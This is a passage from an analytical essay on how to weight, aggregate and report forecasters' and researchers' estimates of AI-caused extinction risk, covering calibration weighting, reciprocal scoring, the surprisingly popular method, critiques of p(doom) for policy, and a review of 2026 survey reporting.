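None of these weights depends on whether anybody is good at forecasting. Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and volcanologists have used to combine experts' judgements, does. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so 90% of the true answers should fall inside their ranges. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is

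weight = calibration × information

and it drops to zero if calibration is below a chosen threshold.

The scores can give experts very different weights. Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. The true answer falls outside the first expert's range twice, once on each side, and the other answers divide evenly around the expert's medians, which gives a perfect calibration score of 1. The true answer falls outside the second expert's range eight times, four on each side, and the rest also divide evenly, which gives a score of about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 160 times the weight of the second. A high information score cannot make up for overconfidence, because information scores vary much less than calibration scores.

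*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, calls the simple average of point forecasts surprisingly robust, so weighting forecasters by past performance may not improve on it. A simple example helps explain why. If two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, the ideal weights are 55% and 45%, which give the average an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% worse. If the analyst misjudges the forecasters' skill and uses 70% and 30%, the variance is 0.598, or almost 10% worse. Weights based on a short record can therefore make the average less accurate than equal weights would, unless forecasters differ greatly in skill.

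The most relevant track record so far comes from the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

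The institute also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have had little systematic effect on the tournament's figures for extinction.

However, this isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, so skilled forecasters had little chance to stand out. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants were, a much larger improvement than choosing the better group could have given.

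A look at the AI questions alone gives a different impression. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
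| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Suppose an analyst gives the groups equal weights, then multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to each of the four outcomes, as Bayes' rule would suggest if the outcomes were independent. The experts' weight rises from 50% to 98%. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, so the weighted average of the two medians rises from 1.7% to 3.0%.

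But the four outcomes are far from independent, since all of them depended on language models improving faster than people had expected. If they count as a single outcome of average difficulty, the experts' weight is only 74%, and the average is 2.3%. The superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The weights therefore depend on whether the analyst uses only the AI questions, believing that knowledge of AI progress is what matters, or all 38, believing that general judgement does.

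Even forecasters with a perfect record on AI progress could be wrong about whether AI will escape human control. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an online essay, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so it is unknown whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

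### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-range questions, checks forecasts against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which forecasters with strong records are divided into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions win larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research.

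The scheme can also reward people for agreeing on nonsense. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer, so the prize alone does not favour the careful estimate. If Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, they have to do it too to match. This solution also requires them to believe that careful research leads everyone to the same number.

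That belief is hard to sustain for p(doom), where people have studied the question for years and still disagree. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. If she gives the two goals importance a and b, her best answer is

answer = (a × own estimate + b × expected answer of others) / (a + b)

The model assumes that everyone receives independent and unbiased evidence, so a respondent expects other people's answers to average out at her own estimate, and she reports it honestly. But a worried specialist in a group of sceptics expects the others to give lower answers. If she believes 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 1.9%, which leaves out most of what she knew.

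The paper acknowledges this danger and suggests using only forecasters with good records, whom others will not suspect of bias. It also discusses private information, which people have reason to leave out if the other team lacks it, and proposes large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone could find, but not with an engineer's confidential knowledge of an unreleased AI system. Cheating and laziness are also risks, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number.

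A randomised experiment in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten outcomes about three and a half weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome (ordinary scoring), another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group was told that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no incentive. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, it did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

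Participants in the experiment tried to predict the forecasts of a panel, which apparently consisted of 17 superforecasters who could themselves win prizes for predicting the real outcomes. The panel therefore had a reason to be accurate. A tournament on extinction by 2100 lacks this safeguard, because each team tries to predict the other's forecasts and neither is rewarded for predicting what actually happens.

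An analyst could also give more weight to tournament participants who predicted other people's answers well. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This may be because people with the best judgement saw less risk, but people's tendency to assume that others think as they do could also produce this result on its own. With five people each, groups A and B have a combined median of 3.5%. If everyone predicted that the median would equal their own answer, the two who said 2% and 5% would predict it best, whatever the real risk.

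Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want to use such scores alongside ordinary accuracy, and argue that even modest gains limited to the next one to five years could save a great many lives. This is sensible because analysts can use the short-range forecasts to check whether people who predict others' answers well also predict events well. Analysts also need to keep predictions of opinion separate from estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on its expert panel after an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers.

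### Surprisingly popular answers

Another method uses respondents' predictions of each other's answers to find cases where the majority is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), respondents answer a yes-or-no question and predict what share of the others will say yes. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, even if most of them chose the other one.

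When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to make the mistake. On average, respondents therefore overestimate the yes vote, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and the method selects it. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two sides were about equally confident.

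Across 490 questions, on subjects from state capitals to skin lesions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It was particularly useful when everyone shared the same background knowledge. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so most of them undervalue an expensive work they don't recognise. When shown a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Majority voting counts the shared knowledge once for every person who has it. The same problem could affect estimates of the probability of extinction if everyone starts from the observation that humanity has survived so far.

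The improvement is smaller for events that have not happened yet. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on sports and elections. The figures are the shares of correct predictions.

| Events | Respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
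| 216 American football games | Students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | People with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method improved the predictions of people who scored well on a knowledge test, by a few games or races, and worsened those of self-described experts. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts from statistical models, outperformed the method in every row.

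The method's theory guarantees only the best answer given the evidence respondents have. Prelec and colleagues accept that if this evidence is incomplete or misleading, the selected answer may be false. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", which is fairer but makes the question about the evidence rather than the world.

The theory also assumes that respondents know how votes would divide in each possible world. In the Philadelphia example, people have a fair idea of how many would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. For p(doom), they would have to know how many researchers would be worried if AI were going to cause a catastrophe and how many would be worried if it were not, and nobody has observed either case.

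Group size matters here too. Suppose members of A and B say whether the risk is at least 10%. Those who say yes predict that 60% of respondents will say yes, and those who say no predict that 20% will.

| People in A | People in B | Actual yes vote | Average predicted yes vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 20% | 28% | No |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 36% | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 60% | 44% | Yes |

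In the second row, the method overturns the majority. If the people who say yes had expected 80% agreement instead of 60%, the average prediction would have been 44% and the answer would have been no. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so the method might well have rejected their answer. Overestimating agreement is a sign of missing a fact in the Philadelphia case, but among these forecasters it may only reflect their social circles.

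## Whether to report a single number at all

Every weighting method produces a single number, and some critics think policymakers should ignore that number however carefully an analyst calculates it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this case in the most detail. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, reposted the essay in 2026 with a preface stressing that these probabilities, unlike almost every other forecast people meet, do not come from a "validated model or method". They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

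### The case against, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which an unexplained number does not provide. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before acting. A forecaster could support an estimate of extinction risk with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

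Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents involving similar drivers. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to fit a trend line, and that such a line would only describe today's technology.

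Forecasters can sometimes use theory in place of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and government. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters mostly explained their estimates with the kind of speculation anyone might offer. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

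A good record on other questions might still earn a forecaster some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who knows them too but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If ε is G's lowest forecast, the number of forecasts needed before F reliably outscores G is of the order of

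1/ε⁴ for the log score, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score

With ε = 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts or a trillion.

These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. F would then need about 140,000 questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and only about 1,400 of them would affect the comparison. A test of only rare events could therefore be much shorter than the essay suggests, though few people would take it. Even a good result would be weak evidence about someone's extinction forecasts, because skill at forecasting bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over.

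Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging helps if forecasters share biases. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Published medians may also influence later estimates, since tournament participants rewarded for predicting other people's answers can start from the last tournament's result. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. This argument gives no reason to think that the true risk is small.

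Better weighting can answer only some of these objections:

| Premise | What it concerns | What better weighting can do |
|---|---|---|
| There are no comparable past cases | Individual estimates | Nothing |
| There is no theory for calculating the risk | Individual estimates | Nothing |
| Nobody can measure skill at forecasting extinction | Individual estimates | Nothing, and it undermines weights based on accuracy |
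| Worried people may reply more often | Aggregation | Correct the mix, if analysts know how worried non-respondents are |
| Some groups consist of people who were already worried | Aggregation | Reduce those groups' influence |
| All groups may share a bias | Both | Nothing |

Shared bias survives every choice of weights. Suppose person i's log-odds equal the correct value θ plus an error b that everyone shares and a personal error e_i. Since the weights sum to one,

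Σ w_i × (θ + b + e_i) = θ + b + Σ w_i × e_i

Good weights can shrink the last term, but they don't change b. If everyone's odds are ten times too high, the pooled odds will also be about ten times too high, whether there are 20 respondents or 2,000.

People also interpret these probabilities differently. Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty in an AI lab, while almost nobody would board a plane with that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

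### Decisions still need a probability

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of Metaculus defends assigning probabilities to unique events. One benefit she sees is accountability, because numerical forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress. This works for test scores and economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but not for extinction. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object that estimates of extinction risk have too little support to guide governments.

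It is harder to answer the point that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the probability of catastrophe p by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would cost L. The measure is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

An official who rejects the measure because of its cost acts as if p were below this threshold, even if nobody writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should turn out well in that case too. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk when they think nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

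The threshold also shows when disagreement matters. According to the political writer Richard Hanania, the estimates of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25%. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, so L is $80,000 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk | Worth its cost if p is above |
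|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research programme | $50 billion | One tenth | 0.0006% |
| Long pause in AI development | $500 trillion in lost benefits | One half | 1.25% |

The research programme is justified at all three quartiles, so the government need not settle whose estimate is right. The pause is justified at the median and upper quartile but not at the lower quartile.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. A planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might forgo transformative AI if the risk could not fall to zero. If people's welfare can rise without limit as they grow richer, the gains might outweigh the risk and forgoing AI may no longer be the best choice, but the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

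Narayanan and Kapoor regard such reasoning as a trap, similar to Pascal's wager that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. If the loss is large enough, almost any p will justify almost any measure. Unlike the pause, the research programme in the table is open to this objection, because it passes even when p is one in 160,000.

Both rows also depend on r, which surveys of p(doom) do not measure. A government could know p exactly and still not know which policy would reduce it. Harford gives a similar example of an accurate forecast that would not have helped, in which a mainframe maker carefully predicted world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

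### What an outsider can infer from the spread

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, when some researchers give estimates as high as 100%. He writes that people can usually trust experts who agree, but that these data show the field "can't agree on anything".

Several of his readers objected. One thought that the policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%: reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That holds for the research programme above and for the pause, since both figures exceed 1.25%. It would not hold for a measure with a threshold of 5%, because only the 17% figure exceeds it.

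Another reader pointed out that some low estimates probably assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Using those estimates to argue against regulation would then be circular, like cancelling a vaccination programme because doctors who assume it will continue expect few cases.

A third warned against treating everything except catastrophe as a benefit, because much of the remaining probability is for futures in which AI never surpasses people. If someone gives catastrophe 10%, little change 60% and great abundance 30%, abundance is three times as likely as catastrophe. Someone who saw only the 10% might think it was nine times as likely.

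Wide disagreement is also not the same as a low estimate. Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' answers spread roughly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an outsider has no idea which of these experts is right and gives every point on the scale equal credence. The outsider's own probability is then

(100% − 0.1%) / ln(1,000) = 14.5%

even though the middle of the scale is only 3.2%. If the scale went down to one in a million, the result would be 7.2% and the middle 0.1%. Being unable to choose between the experts therefore leaves an outsider with a fairly high probability, unless the outsider has some reason to trust the low estimates more.

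### Matching the summary to its use

Expected loss is linear in probability, so someone who is unsure which of several estimates is right needs their mean. If q_j is the credence a person gives to view j, and p_j is the probability of catastrophe according to that view, then

expected loss = L × Σ q_j × p_j

The credences are the decision-maker's own and need not match each group's share of survey respondents. In the imaginary field, where builders say 1% and danger specialists say 10%, the mean of the replies was 4.6%. A minister who thinks there is an 80% chance that the specialists are right should use 8.2%, and one who puts that chance at 20% should use 2.8%. The survey mean suits only a minister whose confidence in the specialists equals their 40% share of the replies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced this choice when the tournament's figures came out far below his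 own 33% estimate and he asked whether to lower it.

A median does not serve this purpose, because a small chance that the worried are right can account for most of the expected loss. The same is true of the 1.6% in Bates' essay. Other purposes need other summaries:

| Purpose | Suitable summary | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate an expected loss | Mean over one's own uncertainty | The credence given to each view |
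| Describe typical opinion | Median | The population and the response rate |
| Show how many people are very worried | Share at or above a threshold | Whether the share includes people exactly at the threshold |
| Show how much people disagree | Histogram and quartiles | The number of respondents in each group |
| Follow opinion over time | Any of these, with fixed group weights | The weights and any change of wording |

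"The median researcher says 10%" is therefore incomplete. A better sentence would be "Among authors in six AI venues who replied in December 2024, the median estimate was 10%", followed by the outcome they were asked about.

### What a full report contains

A histogram on a logarithmic scale, which keeps small probabilities apart, shows most of what a single figure leaves out. Because answers cluster at 1% and 10%, it is better to put the edges of the bars elsewhere, for example at 0.3%, 3% and 30%. Zero cannot be shown on a logarithmic scale, so it needs its own bar, labelled with the number of people in it. Kauk draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of his graph, so readers cannot tell researchers who see no risk from those who see a chance of one in a thousand. A logarithmic scale also squeezes high answers together: the distance from 50% to 99% is slightly shorter than that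 from 1% to 2%. A log-odds scale avoids this, which matters if many people answer above 50%.

A histogram matters most when estimates form two clusters. Suppose 50 people answer 1% or less, 50 answer 30% or more, and one answers 7%. The median is 7%, an estimate only one of the 101 respondents gave. Without that person, the median could be 15.5% (halfway between 1% and 30%), an estimate nobody gave.

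A mean can also fall in a range that few respondents chose. After the talk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 56.9%, but the shares reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* imply that at most 13 of the 89 respondents chose the band from 40% to 60%.

The rest of a full report fits in two small tables. This is how it could look for the invented groups A and B, with 15 and 5 respondents:

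| Group | Respondents | Zeros | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | At least 1% | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% | 80% |

| Weighting | Pooled median | Pooled mean | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every respondent equal | 1% | 6.8% | 20% |
| Both groups equal | 3.5% | 12.9% | 40% |
| Target population, if A is 90% of it | 0.5% | 3.2% | 8% |

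The first table shows that the groups hardly overlap, and the second shows that the pooled figure depends heavily on the weights. Reporting each group's mean and, if possible, the individual answers would also let readers apply their own weights.

The report should also count people who decline to give a probability. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and some thought too little was known to estimate it. A median of the numerical answers would leave out this last group, who agree most with Narayanan and Kapoor.

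### Reports from 2026

The Los Angeles Times article of September 2026 falls well short of this standard. The summary above it attributes the estimate of more than 10% to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", but the article quotes that figure only from Hubinger and gives no survey result. Axios lists figures between 10% and 25% from four people, for different outcomes and deadlines, and includes no figure from a sceptic.

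Opinion polls often replace probabilities with words. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports under its headline that about two thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Some people may call a 1% chance of extinction moderate, while others may mean 30%. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives more detail on a poll of over 2,000 people in each of six countries. Between 55% and 65% chose an answer that described the destruction of humanity by AI as almost inevitable or as a substantial or moderate risk. On average, 12% chose "almost inevitable" and 25.8% chose "moderate". Without the moderate answers, the average would fall to between 29% and 39%, so the majority depends on them. Irtafax notes that the results describe public fears and do not estimate the probability.

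The Harvard survey does better because its report names the audience, warns that people chose to attend, and gives the mean, the median and results by familiarity with the subject. But it groups all answers below 5% into one band, which hides the range where most of the tournament's forecasters disagreed. The bands also exaggerate the effect of the talk. The abstract leads with the median, which rose from 50% to 70% after the talk because the middle respondent moved up one band. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

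Among the news reports, Portfolio's article on the AI Impacts survey comes closest to a full summary. It gives the population, the response rate, the median, the mean, and the shares of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more and at 25% or more (about a quarter of them). It also explains that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. It omits the lower quartile, so readers don't learn that another quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less.
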